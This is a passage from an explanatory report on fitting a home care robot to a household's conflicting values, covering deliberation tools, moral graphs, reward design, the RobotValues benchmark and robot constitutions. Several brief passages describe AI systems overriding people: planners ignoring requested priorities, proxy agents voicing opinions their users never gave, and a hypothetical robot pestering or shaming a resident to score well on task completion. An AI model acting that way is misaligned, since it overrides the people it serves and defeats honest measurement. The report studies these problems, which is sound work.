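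Soucar and Steen's best argument is that people can read the compass. A care agency could keep a record of it and notice that the weight on autonomy had been falling for months in one home. A nurse could then ask the woman about the change while the robot was out of the room, and the agency could compare her with residents whose robots never raise the subject. That comparison would roughly substitute for Carroll and colleagues' policy of doing nothing, which nobody can observe in a home where the robot is already talking.

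## Deliberation in groups

The woman can work out with a nurse what she wants from the robot, but her daughter also has views about missed doses, and each of the three knows things the others don't. In deliberation, people exchange reasons, which may change what they want before anyone combines their views. Suppose the daughter insists on a phone call because she thinks the evening tablet is for her mother's heart, and the nurse tells her it is a vitamin. The daughter may then stop insisting, without being outvoted.

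In the medicine example, this changes the scores but not the weights. If skipping a vitamin is nearly harmless, leaving after one reminder (A) might score 8 for safety instead of 1. Even someone who puts a weight of 0.8 on safety then prefers A, which scores 8.2 overall, to calling the daughter (B), which scores 7.4. A vote held before the conversation would have counted the daughter's mistake as a preference. Bargaining would also have left the mistake in place, since people can trade concessions, as the delegates in a moral parliament do, without persuading each other.

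*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gives two more reasons not to average people's values or pick the most popular ones. People often disagree because they live in different circumstances, and averaging loses the information about which value suits which circumstances. People also learn over time what matters to them, and averaging gives no extra weight to those who have learned the most.

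### The case for deliberation, and the objections

Supporters of deliberative democracy think that people have more reason to accept a decision if they could hear and answer the arguments for it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give the example of kidney transplants in the United States. In the early 2000s, the allocation rules considered time on the waiting list and the years of life a patient could expect to gain. Critics asked whether this was unfair to the elderly and whether it ignored urgent cases. Patients, doctors and advocates debated the rules in many rounds of consultation, a process that took 20 years and produced an algorithm that weighs ten variables.

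The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma behind such delays. A process can include everyone, treat them equally or have them think carefully about the issue, but it is hard to do all three. A referendum includes everyone equally but involves little careful thought, while a citizens' assembly gives a small group time to think.

Discussion can also make disagreements and decisions worse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) lists several known problems: some people have more influence than others, some adopt extreme positions to pull the group their way, and loyalty to a side can entrench beliefs. Research has found that citizens' assemblies can bring opinions together or polarise them, and can lead to better or worse decisions. In a household, the woman may depend on her daughter for shopping and company,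 so she may agree to phone calls that she would refuse if a stranger asked.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a separate objection by Volpe, that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, because people should be free to finish a discussion still disagreeing. Discussion also cannot resolve some conflicts. If the daughter wants to know her mother's diagnosis and the mother wants to keep it private, they may understand each other perfectly and still want incompatible things. The household then needs a vote, a right or a rule about who decides.

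### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested whether a language model could help people find common ground. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Groups of about five people in the UK discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

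1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, usually with a reason.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a ranked-choice voting rule selects the best ones. Near-copies of a draft can't split the vote.
4. The members rank the selected statements themselves, and each writes a private critique of the winner.
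5. The language model drafts revised statements, the members rank those, and each then chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. In one comparison with human mediators, across 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The mediators had some training and a financial incentive, but they weren't professionals, and the comparison covered only first drafts. The benefit of critiques is clearer. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They also ranked revisions that used their critiques above revisions that ignored them, so the preference didn't come just from their extra effort.

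People's own positions also shifted. Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the gap between the percentage who agree with a proposal and the percentage who disagree, and found that it rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides can turn a 3–2 split into 4–1, which raises the gap from 20 to 60 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such change in every five groups. Participants reported no change in their view in 60 per cent of rounds.

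Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without mediation, and their group agreement didn't change. So the drafted statements had an effect that reading other people's opinions alone did not. But these people couldn't reply to each other, so the result doesn't show that the machine works better than a face-to-face conversation. An exploratory analysis also found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the mediation mattered more than whether a person or a machine did it.

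Group agreement can also rise because a minority gives in. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. The statements were more even-handed. Minorities made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

The researchers then held an online citizens' assembly in which 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, discussed the same nine questions. Views moved in a consistent direction on five of them. For example, support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Views on Brexit didn't move. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts, although a test on so few groups could easily miss a modest effect. The assembly heard no expert testimony, and the machine doesn't check facts. If everyone in a household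 wrongly believed that the vitamin was a heart drug, it would draft a statement based on that mistake.

The original team ran all of these replications. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that the reward model may be less accurate for people who don't write standard English, which would give those people less influence on which drafts the group sees. They add that maximising endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and merging the statements in stages, but they haven't tested this. They also note that private mediation may not build the trust that people develop face to face, which a family will still need long after settling the question of phone calls.

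People may also not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The participants did not see examples of what an AI mediator writes.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that the Habermas Machine wins agreement by being vague. Its more ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones, while the share of people who disagreed hardly changed. Vagueness therefore seems to reduce enthusiasm without winning over opponents. However, the ambiguity scores came from simulated readers, so the finding depends on how accurately the simulation represents real ones.

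For a robot, the main limitation is that people can endorse a statement without agreeing on what to do. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues point out that a group statement may describe a range of views, and that people may endorse it because the process was fair. Everyone could approve the statement "Some of us want a phone call and others want her left alone", but a robot can't act on it.

### Values cards and the moral graph

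Klingefjord and colleagues' method, moral graph elicitation, asks people which values are wiser in which contexts. They tried it with 500 people, chosen to represent the US population by age, sex and politics. Each chose one of three questions that someone might put to a chatbot, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The process had these steps:

1. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asks what the answer should take into account. If the person replies with a slogan, it asks about choices they have made in their own life and what they paid attention to.
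2. It writes a values card, which lists what someone with that value attends to, and the person edits the card until they are satisfied.
3. The program merges duplicate cards. GPT-4 then writes stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and participants say whether that person became wiser.
4. If a majority say yes, the program draws an arrow from the old value to the new one for that context. The arrows and cards form the moral graph.

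Here, a new value is "wiser" than an old one if someone who has learned it no longer needs the old one in that context. The new value either clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else that matters.

A values card grounds a value in a description, which shows differences that a single word would leave unclear. Farid and Grete mean different things by "respect", so his card would be about noticing when someone has said no, and hers would be about finding the right moment to try again.

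The program ranks the cards with PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders devised for web pages. A card scores highly if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring cards. Suppose a care home's graph has four cards and three arrows. "Follow the care plan" and "don't be a nuisance" both lead to "look after her health without hovering", and that leads to "let her decide in advance". With the usual damping factor of 0.85, the scores are:

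| Card | Arrows leading to it | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| Let her decide in advance | 1 | 0.41 |
| Look after her health without hovering | 2 | 0.34 |
| Follow the care plan | 0 | 0.13 |
| Don't be a nuisance | 0 | 0.13 |

Counting arrows would have put the health card first, but PageRank puts deciding in advance first because it improves on a card that itself improves on two others. Ranking values this way can help a minority with relevant experience. In the trial, women who had considered an abortion mentioned "informed autonomy" most often. As more people took part, that value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. However, a single arrow can also decide the result, since the health card would win without the arrow between the top two cards.

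The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. The interviews produced a values card for 97 per cent of participants. In a later survey, 89 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their own value had a fair place in the graph. Seventy per cent said they had learned something about other people's values. These results are good evidence that people like the process.

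The evidence that the graph records wisdom is weaker. Participants read reasons written by GPT-4 instead of exchanging their own. These reasons came in stories designed to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues accept that a convincing story might sway people. Each participant judged three stories, so each arrow received at most 15 judgements on average. Showing other participants a story in which someone moves in the opposite direction would be a useful check. If most of them also saw a gain in wisdom, the arrow would reflect the storytelling. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes such graphs as a way to identify a group's wisest values, which is a stronger claim than this one trial can support.

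The method also leaves out some conflicts. About 4 per cent of the time, Klingefjord and colleagues found no value that both sides considered wiser, and the graph then gives no recommendation. They expect cycles where one side can gain only if the other loses, and suggest handling these with separate models for different people, or with voting. The mother and daughter's disagreement about the diagnosis would probably be one of these conflicts.

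### An option that nobody had listed

Suppose the missed tablet in the medicine example really is for the woman's heart, and she, her daughter and the nurse discuss what the robot should do. The woman says she doesn't mind phone calls as such, but hates finding out afterwards that the robot has made one. The daughter says she mainly wants to be sure someone will notice. The nurse adds that one missed dose can usually wait until morning but two in a row can't.

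They agree on a new option, E, in which the robot asks the woman once a month whom it may call if she refuses a tablet and how long it should wait before calling. Suppose E scores 7 for safety and 8 for autonomy.

| Option | Safety | Autonomy | Utility, safety-minded (60%) | Utility, autonomy-minded (40%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: remind once and leave | 1 | 9 | 2.6 | 7.4 | 4.52 |
| B: call the daughter at once | 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 5.48 |
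| C: keep reminding, call later | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E: ask her in advance when to call | 7 | 8 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 7.44 |

E is best by the mean, the worst-off rule and the geometric mean, so the household no longer has to choose between these rules. The safety-minded would still prefer B by 0.2. No weighting of the original options could have produced E. The safety and autonomy scores of each original option add up to 10 or less, so the same is true of any random mixture of A, B and C, while E's scores add up to 15.

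The scores are invented, and E looks this good only if the woman gives a reasonable answer. If she tells the robot never to call anyone, E leads to the same outcome as A, with a safety score of 1. The three might therefore add a rule that the robot tells the nurse after two missed doses in a row, whatever the woman has said. If she doesn't accept this, the original conflict returns, but it affects far fewer evenings.

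### From an agreement to a reward

The household now has a few sentences, which a reinforcement-learning agent can't train on directly. The robot first needs an action for asking the woman and a place in its state to record her answer. Without these, its policy can't express E, however good the reward is. Somebody then has to turn the sentences into weights, constraints or labelled trajectories.

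Weights are the least suitable here. *VALUEFLOW* describes a way to extract a profile from a person's or group's text, with an intensity for each value. But its program calibrates each value separately, so a 6 for safety and a 3 for autonomy wouldn't mean that safety matters twice as much. Language models also read the same text differently. When several models scored texts directly, the scores changed sign from one model to another for 48 per cent of them, which means that one model saw support for a value where another saw opposition. Having the models rank texts against each other reduced this to 29 per cent. And even perfect weights would lose the agreement itself, since "safety and autonomy matter equally" doesn't contain the idea of asking in advance. (The kidney algorithm did turn deliberation into a weighted score, but there the participants discussed the variables themselves.)

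A constraint preserves more of the agreement. Let $L(s)$ be the set of people the woman has approved, as recorded in state $s$, let $w(s)$ be true once the agreed wait is over, and let $m(s)$ be the number of heart tablets she has missed in a row. The robot may call person $p$ only if

$$\big(p \in L(s) \ \text{and} \ w(s)\big) \quad \text{or} \quad \big(p = \text{nurse} \ \text{and} \ m(s) \ge 2\big)$$

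The program removes every other call from the available actions, so no amount of reward can make the robot break the rule. The nurse can read and check the rule. But it only limits calls, so the household would need another rule for when the robot must call someone. Neither rule would determine how the robot should word a reminder.

Labelled trajectories can cover these remaining details. Klingefjord and colleagues outline two ways to get labels from a moral graph, though they tested neither in their paper. Annotators or a language model could look up the top value for the context and rate how well each response follows it. Or a program could generate one response for each value and rank the responses by the values' positions in the graph. For the robot, each response would be a simulated evening, and the ratings or rankings would train an ordinary reward model.

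Whoever labels the evenings has to interpret the text. Dong and colleagues cite a study by Clifford and colleagues in which different models applying the same written principles agreed only 73 per cent of the time. If each answer is a yes or no and the models err independently, that means each departs from the more common reading about 16 per cent of the time. A household can find such problems before training by testing its text on specific cases. Dong and colleagues ask each reader whether a text permits a case and whether it prohibits it, and combine the two answers into a number from 0 (prohibits) to 1 (permits). If $\bar{x}$ is the average over all readers, the disagreement about the case is

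$$d = 4\,\bar{x}\,(1-\bar{x})$$

which is 0 if everyone gives the same clear answer and 1 if they are evenly split. A text's ambiguity is the average of $d$ over all the cases.

Suppose ten people read the household's agreement and consider three phone calls. In the first case, the robot calls a neighbour who isn't on the list, and all ten say the text prohibits it, so $d = 0$. In the second, the woman approved the call last week but now says "don't you dare", and the readers split five to five, so $d = 1$. In the third, she has a fever and seems confused, and seven say the call is permitted, so $d = 0.84$. The average is 0.61. The household could add a sentence about which instruction counts when she changes her mind, then ask the same people about the same cases again, because the scores are comparable only if both stay the same.

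Developers have trained language models on the results of public participation. In collective constitutional AI, which Klingefjord and colleagues use as a comparison, members of the public submit and vote on principles, and a language model uses the winning principles to generate training comparisons. The winning principles tend to be vague. One is to choose the response with "the most good qualities", which wouldn't help a robot decide whether to phone. The Habermas Machine's reward model, trained on people's rankings during deliberation, scores statements rather than behaviour. None of these projects trained a robot's policy, so the path described here for the care robot is a proposal that combines parts researchers have tested only separately, if at all.

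LaCroix argues that alignment is a continuing matter of governance. If so, the household should also set a date, perhaps in three months, to discuss the agreement again once they know what the robot did.

### Language models as stand-ins

Few households will meet to discuss every setting of a robot, so a care agency might simulate the deliberation, with a language model standing in for each value archetype. The agency would write a profile of each archetype from its members' answers and prompt each stand-in for an opinion on a case. Another model would draft statements for the stand-ins to rank and criticise, and the drafting would continue until one statement had broad support among them. The agency could run hundreds of cases overnight.

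*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the Habermas Machine already infers how much each person would like a statement instead of asking them. In the experiments, however, people then cast their own votes.

In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe a public website where AI agents deliberate for absent users. An agent interviews its user, stores what it learns, and later joins discussions without the user. It writes an opinion, can propose a statement for the group, and ranks others' statements. The website had hosted 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions when the researchers analysed it.

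The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. On a similarity measure where 1 means identical, opinions that agents wrote without first interviewing their users on the topic averaged 0.745 within a deliberation, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions started with the same words. Agents with longer user profiles did not write more distinctive opinions. This pattern suggests that the opinions came partly from the language model rather than from the users, although only 33 opinions followed topic interviews and similarity doesn't prove that an opinion is wrong.

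Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site ever revised one. The other 83 may never have looked at the opinions submitted for them, so the lack of revisions doesn't show that they were satisfied.

The winning statements were also hard to act on. Low and colleagues had two language models rate them from 1 to 5, where 2 means a direction without specifics and 4 means a commitment ready to implement. Statements from the site's normal method scored 2.2 with one model and 1.5 with the other. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9 but represented the agents less well. A robot needs a statement that scores close to 4, so the agency would probably have to make the winning statement more specific afterwards, which could lose some of its support.

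Direct comparisons with people are limited. Dong and colleagues had 30 people judge each of 20 university speech policies, and had a language model simulate readers for the same policies. The two rankings of the policies by ambiguity had a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is close enough to help find badly worded rules, but not to replace human readers. The study tested whether simulated and real readers disagree about the same policies, so it doesn't show that any simulated reader matches a particular person.

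Stand-ins for the two archetypes would also leave Carla, who falls between them, without a representative who shares her view. They wouldn't know that this woman hates finding out about calls afterwards, the fact that led the household to option E. Deliberation is useful largely because people bring up things that nobody thought to put in a profile.

Even a perfect simulation couldn't give the woman's consent. To consent to the robot telling the nurse about missed doses, she has to know what she is agreeing to, be free to refuse, and be able to change her mind. If a model predicts with 95 per cent accuracy that she would say yes and the agency acts on that prediction, she loses her chance to refuse, and the 5 per cent of people it is wrong about may never find out that the agency used a prediction in place of their answer. Dong and colleagues warn that simulated readers could make it look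 as though an organisation had consulted people when it hadn't.

Simulation is better suited to preparing for the real conversation. The stand-ins could find cases that a draft agreement doesn't cover, such as the evening when the woman has a fever, and suggest wordings for the family to reject or improve. The nurse could then bring the family a few difficult cases to discuss instead of hundreds.

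## Putting plural values into a working robot

Once a household has agreed on whom the robot may call, the robot still has to follow that agreement. Many current designs have two main parts. A planner, often a vision-language model, uses the camera image and the task to pick the next step in words, such as "bring her a glass of water". A motor policy turns that step into movements of the arms and wheels.

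The medicine example mostly concerns the planner, because the planner chooses among reminding, leaving and phoning. A developer can influence that choice by changing the planner's written instructions, training it further, or changing the list of steps it may choose from. A separate program can also check each step before the motor policy carries it out, and the household's rule about calls would fit best in that program. The motor policy also involves value judgments, such as how close to pass a frail person or how fast to hand over a knife. Kim and colleagues aim their learned rewards at this level, for fairly simple machines such as exoskeletons and mobility aids, which they expect to reach the market before general-purpose robots. But plural values in the motor policy alone would not correct a wrong decision by the planner.

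### How planners choose when values conflict

*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) introduces RobotValues, a dataset for testing planners on such decisions. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot could mop the floor before someone slips or try to comfort her, and neither choice is simply correct.

They made the scenes almost entirely with AI models:

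1. The program draws a respondent from the World Values Survey, which here covers 64 countries, and adds a room and a time of day. A language model writes a scene that fits these details and lists the people whom the robot's decision affects.
2. A language model writes 17 possible actions for the scene, each meant to favour a different value from two lists in earlier robotics research.
3. A language model writes each affected person's reaction to each action. From these reactions, it extracts the one value that the action most favours.
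4. An image generator draws the scene from the robot's viewpoint, with no part of the robot visible.
5. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, filters out faulty samples at each stage and merges actions that are nearly the same. One of the researchers then spent about 30 hours checking the remaining images.

Of the 16,000 initial scenes, 8,707 remained, with 59,612 actions, about seven per scene. GPT-5.4-mini also matched each action's value to one of ten household norms, such as safety, privacy, efficiency and accommodation (fitting in with what people are doing).

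In the default-choice test, the planner gets the image, a short description of the situation and a list of actions, and must pick the most appropriate one. Han and colleagues ran each scene five times, with the actions in a different order each time. They counted every choice as a win for the chosen action's norm over the norms of the rejected actions, then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results. Across ten models, safety and accommodation tended to score high, while privacy and the security of sensitive information scored low.

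In the value-conditioned test, the prompt also names a norm to prioritise. The table gives the percentage of correct choices when that norm matched the model's default choice and when it didn't.

| Model | Requested norm matches default | Requested norm conflicts with default |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 77.8 | 18.5 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-2B | 71.8 | 13.4 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 78.7 | 17.6 |
| Molmo2-8B | 76.3 | 19.6 |
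| Molmo2-ER | 70.9 | 20.4 |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 69.1 | 19.7 |
| InternVL3-2B | 65.3 | 16.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.7 | 24.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 76.3 | 20.7 |
| RLDX-1-VLM | 72.9 | 21.9 |
| Random choice | about 35 | about 20 |

When the requested norm conflicted with the default, the models failed about 80 per cent of the time, roughly the rate expected from choosing at random. The instruction had some effect, since a model that always repeated its default choice would have failed every time. But a care agency that wrote "privacy first" into a robot's prompt would probably get a robot that still put safety first in most cases where the two conflicted.

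Han and colleagues identify two causes. The models often failed to recognise which value an action favoured, and they did better when they recognised it. They also had difficulty departing from their default choice. Even when a model had recognised the value correctly, its accuracy in the conflicting cases was only 15.9 to 29.3 per cent.

More specific instructions helped a little. When the prompt named a detailed value, such as "gentle deference to support elderly independence", accuracy in conflicting cases ranged from 15.9 to 31.2 per cent. Further training helped much more. Training the smallest Qwen model on 70 per cent of the scenes raised its accuracy in conflicting cases from 18 to 78 per cent on scenes it hadn't seen. The unseen scenes came from the same process as the training scenes, so the model may partly have learned how GPT-5.4-mini assigns labels. On a separate test, in which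 models choose answers that express a given value from Schwartz's theory, accuracy rose only from 48.0 to 53.5 per cent.

### What synthetic scenes can't show

RobotValues counts an answer as wrong when it disagrees with a label that a language model produced. Two of the researchers checked the automatic filters on about 100 samples at each stage. Agreement was good on most individual criteria but weaker on the overall decision to accept a scene, with an F1 score of 0.68. (F1 accounts for both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected scenes, and a perfect score is 1.) These audits covered the filters but not the separate step of matching each action to one of ten norms. Phoning a nurse instead of the daughter protects both health and privacy, but it gets only one label.

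The low score for privacy is also hard to interpret. The instructions for step 2 required an action for every value, even one that fitted the scene badly. Later filters removed implausible actions, but the remaining privacy actions may still have been less sensible on average than the safety ones. Han and colleagues compared the models with each other and not with people choosing in the same scenes, so we don't know how often a resident would have picked privacy.

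The models whose names give a size have between 2 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Han and colleagues left out Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model for robots, because of its cost and usage limits. They tested two model families, Cosmos-Reason2 and InternVL3, at two sizes each, and in both families the larger model did better in conflicting cases. Larger planners might therefore follow such instructions more reliably, but a developer should test the particular model rather than assume this.

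### Written rules for robots

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that a developer places in front of every request to the model. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generate such rules from pictures of real homes and offices. A vision-language model proposes a dangerous change to a picture, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator makes the change. The vision-language model then writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, and rules against the bad ones.

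This produces thousands of rules. The best method found for combining them, auto-merge, goes through the list and adds a rule only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and it creates no ethical conflict. That keeps the constitution consistent, but an early rule about safety could exclude a later one about privacy because the two values conflict.

One constitution made this way has 18 rules, including always prioritising human safety, reporting concerns to the appropriate people, respecting privacy, and getting consent before acting. In the medicine example, the safety and reporting rules favour calling the daughter, while the privacy and consent rules count against it. The word "always" seems to settle the conflict in favour of safety, even when the risk is small, such as when the missed tablet is a vitamin.

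A process called auto-amending can catch such cases. A language model invents a situation in which following a rule would be wrong, adds an exception to the rule, and repeats this until it finds no more problems. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human and so might stop it performing life-saving surgery. An amendment about minimising harm allows the surgery. For one generated constitution, amending raised agreement with human labels from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent, and the best constitution reached 84.3 per cent. But after ten rounds, the rules tend to become general and wordy.

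These scores are consistent with the poor results in RobotValues because the tasks differ. Here, the model only judges whether an instruction is undesirable, and guessing would be right about half the time if the answers were balanced. Judging one step at a time may be easier for a model than choosing against its own default, so a constitution seems more promising as a check on the planner than as a way to change the planner's choices. The scores also measure agreement with a single label. Where opinions might differ, the researchers had people vote on that label, so a constitution could get full marks even if 40 per cent of voters objected to every answer.

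Sermanet and colleagues don't recommend one constitution for all robots. A factory may want its robots to stop whenever people are near, while a hospital needs them to keep working. People can read and edit a constitution's rules, which is an advantage over a neural network's reward. The researchers also propose, but haven't built, a separate "safety brain" that would check every step and that users couldn't tamper with.

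### What people want in household conflicts

The ten norms in RobotValues come from *Perceptions of domestic robots' normative behavior across cultures* (Li, Milani and colleagues, 2019), which surveyed people in China and the United States. Removing careless answers left 301 American and 435 Chinese participants. Each read 15 situations and rated every possible response by the robot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Because people rated each response separately, they could approve of two at once, which a forced choice would have hidden.

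In one situation, a robot keeps to the right of a hallway and meets someone walking towards it on the same side. Both the Chinese and American participants wanted the robot to give way, but the Chinese participants were more tolerant of a robot that kept to its side, rating this 3.34 on average, compared with 2.65 for the Americans.

The American and Chinese participants disagreed more about how a robot should respond when asked to judge an outfit. The Americans preferred honesty (5.40) to tact (3.94). The Chinese participants preferred tact (5.14) to honesty (4.69), but favoured honesty when the outfit was a stranger's. A rule such as "honesty before feelings" would therefore need to depend on who is asking as well as on the country.

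Country is still a poor guide to an individual's preferences, since it explained 10 per cent of the variation in the ratings for tact and about 5 per cent for honesty. The American participants were also ten years older on average, so some of the difference may be due to age. A company could use such a survey to choose a robot's first settings in each country, but many residents would probably want something else.

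### Households and caregivers who disagree

Survey results can't determine whether a robot should side with a particular mother or her daughter. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) discusses this problem as part of a framework for proactive robots, which decide for themselves what needs doing. The framework has three levels. A reactive robot knows both the person's goal and how the person will pursue it. At the next level, the robot knows only the goal, and at the highest level it knows neither and has to infer what would help. The care robot works at the highest level when the woman refuses her pill and nobody has told it what to do.

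The framework judges a robot by comparing what happens with it to what would have happened without it. If $\Delta V$ is the change in the value of the goals people achieve and $\Delta C$ is the change in the total effort of the person and the robot, the robot's benefit is

$$\Delta V - \Delta C$$

A robot with several users has to learn what each of them values and resolve the inconsistencies. Patel and Chernova suggest that it needs some hierarchy of control or ownership. Relatives, caregivers, doctors and the law may also impose constraints, and a doctor might even tell the robot to protect the patient's autonomy. Patel and Chernova call weighing these constraints against the user's own wishes "a genuine ethical problem". They don't propose a rule for doing so or test one in their experiments.

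They place fixed legal and ethical constraints, such as Asimov's laws, at the top of the hierarchy. But the surgery case shows that even a top-ranked rule needs interpretation.

The household could use a hierarchy that gives each person the final say in their own area, rather than ranking the people in one fixed order. The nurse would decide how long a heart tablet can safely wait, the mother would decide who hears about her health, and the daughter would decide when her own phone may ring at night. This would settle many disputes without anyone comparing utilities. The household would still need to agree on an exception for when the tablet can't wait any longer and the mother wants nobody to know.

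### Noticing that a value is at stake

A robot can't protect the woman's privacy if it doesn't notice that privacy is involved. While tidying the kitchen, it may find a closed notebook that could be a diary or a shopping list. RobotValues avoids this difficulty because its instructions for creating scenes require a conflict that one image can show, without relying only on private memories or earlier agreements. The planner then gets a description of the situation and a list of actions that already reflects the values involved.

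A planner can also do well on some tests without using the images. Sermanet and colleagues found that many of their generated questions could be answered from the text alone, so they added 59 images by hand with instructions such as "place finger under this", which is safe or dangerous depending on the object.

It would be tiresome if the robot asked whenever privacy might be involved. Suppose privacy is at stake in 20 of every 1,000 scenes, and the robot recognises 90 per cent of these but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. It would ask 116 questions, and only 18 would be necessary. It would be better for the woman to mark private things when the robot arrives, such as the notebook, her bedroom and the drawer with letters from the hospital. The robot can treat any other closed notebook or envelope as private until someone tells it otherwise. This rule will sometimes make the robot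 less useful, but it doesn't require the robot to recognise a diary from its cover.

### Learning from very few answers

If the woman refuses her pill once a week and reacts to the robot each time, she will take almost a year to give the 50 labels that some of Kim and colleagues' simulated users gave. The robot can start sooner with a reward learned from similar people, if the agency has few enough policies to test them all properly. She could then judge a few contrasting evenings, either recorded or simulated.

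Patel and Chernova cite user studies in which people preferred robots that learn their habits by watching them over robots that need constant instructions. With their method, GAP, a robot observes someone's routine, predicts which household objects they will need, and puts those objects in place beforehand. If the person moves an object back, the robot becomes less likely to repeat the action.

The robot can learn the woman's breakfast routine well by watching her, but it learns little about her values that way. She has never phoned her daughter to report her own missed dose, so her habits don't show what she would want the robot to do about one, but she can tell it in a sentence. For rare, important decisions, a few explicit instructions seem better than any amount of observation.

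### Guests who never gave feedback

In another situation from the survey, a robot at a dinner party overhears a conversation and works out that a guest may be allergic to something in the next dish. Li and colleagues offered three responses: interrupt and tell everyone, tell only the host, or do nothing. The guest hasn't trained the robot or agreed to its settings, and may not have realised it was listening.

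The robot could quietly tell the guest what is in the dish, an option missing from all three responses. That would protect the guest's health and reveal nothing private, because the guest already knows about the allergy. The general remedy is to protect bystanders with cautious defaults that the owner can't switch off. The robot could let guests know that it can hear them, raise concerns first with the person they affect, and keep no record of what it overhears. It would tell someone else only if the danger were serious and the guest couldn't respond.

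RobotValues counts guests, relatives elsewhere and service workers as affected people when a decision concerns them. Developers can use scenes that include them to check whether a planner accounts for bystanders at all. But a language model wrote the bystanders' reactions, so a good score wouldn't show that real guests accept the robot's behaviour.

### Actions that nobody can undo

In another RobotValues scene, a robot is sorting the contents of a storage area into bins for donation or disposal while the owner looks through a box of mementos. She can move a chair back if the robot puts it in the wrong place, but she can't recover a letter from her late husband if the robot throws it away. A phone call can't be undone either, because the daughter can't forget what she has heard.

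Patel and Chernova want proactive robots to distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones, and they count answering a robot's questions as a cost to the user. A simple rule combines the two ideas. Let $p$ be the probability that an action is a mistake, $L$ the loss if it is, and $c$ the cost of a question. The robot should ask first if

$$pL > c$$

With $c = 1$ and a loss of 100 for the letter, the robot should ask when the chance of a mistake is above 1 per cent. If the loss for the misplaced chair is only 2, it can go ahead without asking unless that chance is above 50 per cent.

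A robot can also make an action easier to undo. If it kept doubtful items in a box for a month before disposal, the loss might fall from 100 to 2, and it would rarely need to interrupt. For phone calls, it could first announce the call and give the woman a minute to stop it. The formula puts a letter and an interruption on one scale, and someone who thinks they are incommensurable will reject that. That person could list the things the robot must never discard without asking.

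Irreversible actions also make learning harder. GAP estimates whether people accept an action partly from how often they reverse it. If a designer applied this rule to phone calls, every call would look acceptable, because nobody can undo a call.

### No time to ask

Sometimes the robot has to act before anyone can answer. Li and colleagues asked what it should do if a fire starts or a pipe bursts while its owner is in the bathroom. These are the average ratings for both emergencies together:

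| Response | American participants | Chinese participants |
|---|---|---|
| Enter at once | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| Knock first | 4.32 | 4.79 |

People in both countries were more willing to let the robot enter at once for a fire than for a burst pipe. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points, much more than the difference between the countries, so neither response would be a safe guess for a particular person.

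The household should therefore choose a rule before an emergency, and the rule can depend on the danger. For a fire, the robot could knock and enter at the same moment, which adds almost no delay. For a burst pipe, it could knock and wait ten seconds. Following a stored rule is also faster than reasoning about the conflict from the beginning. Sermanet and colleagues found that prompting a model to reason before answering improved its agreement with people but required more computation. They also warn that the small models suited to quick responses may lack enough knowledge about safety.

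Nobody can list every emergency in advance. For those not listed, the best default is probably for the robot to prevent serious injury with the least intrusive action available, then tell the owner what it did and why. A household that disagrees can then change the rule before the next emergency.

### Tests that count only finished tasks

Han and colleagues point out that tests of household robots mostly measure whether the robot completes a task and how efficiently. A robot that pestered a woman until she took all her pills would get a perfect score for task completion. So would one that told her neighbours each time she refused, if this shamed her into taking them.

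Even for ordinary chores, a robot's score can depend heavily on how the test represents the person. Patel and Chernova tested two earlier methods that predict which objects someone will move. An offline test compares the predictions with a fixed record of the person's day. A closed-loop test lets the robot act and a simulated person respond, so it also captures some of the robot's influence on what people do next.

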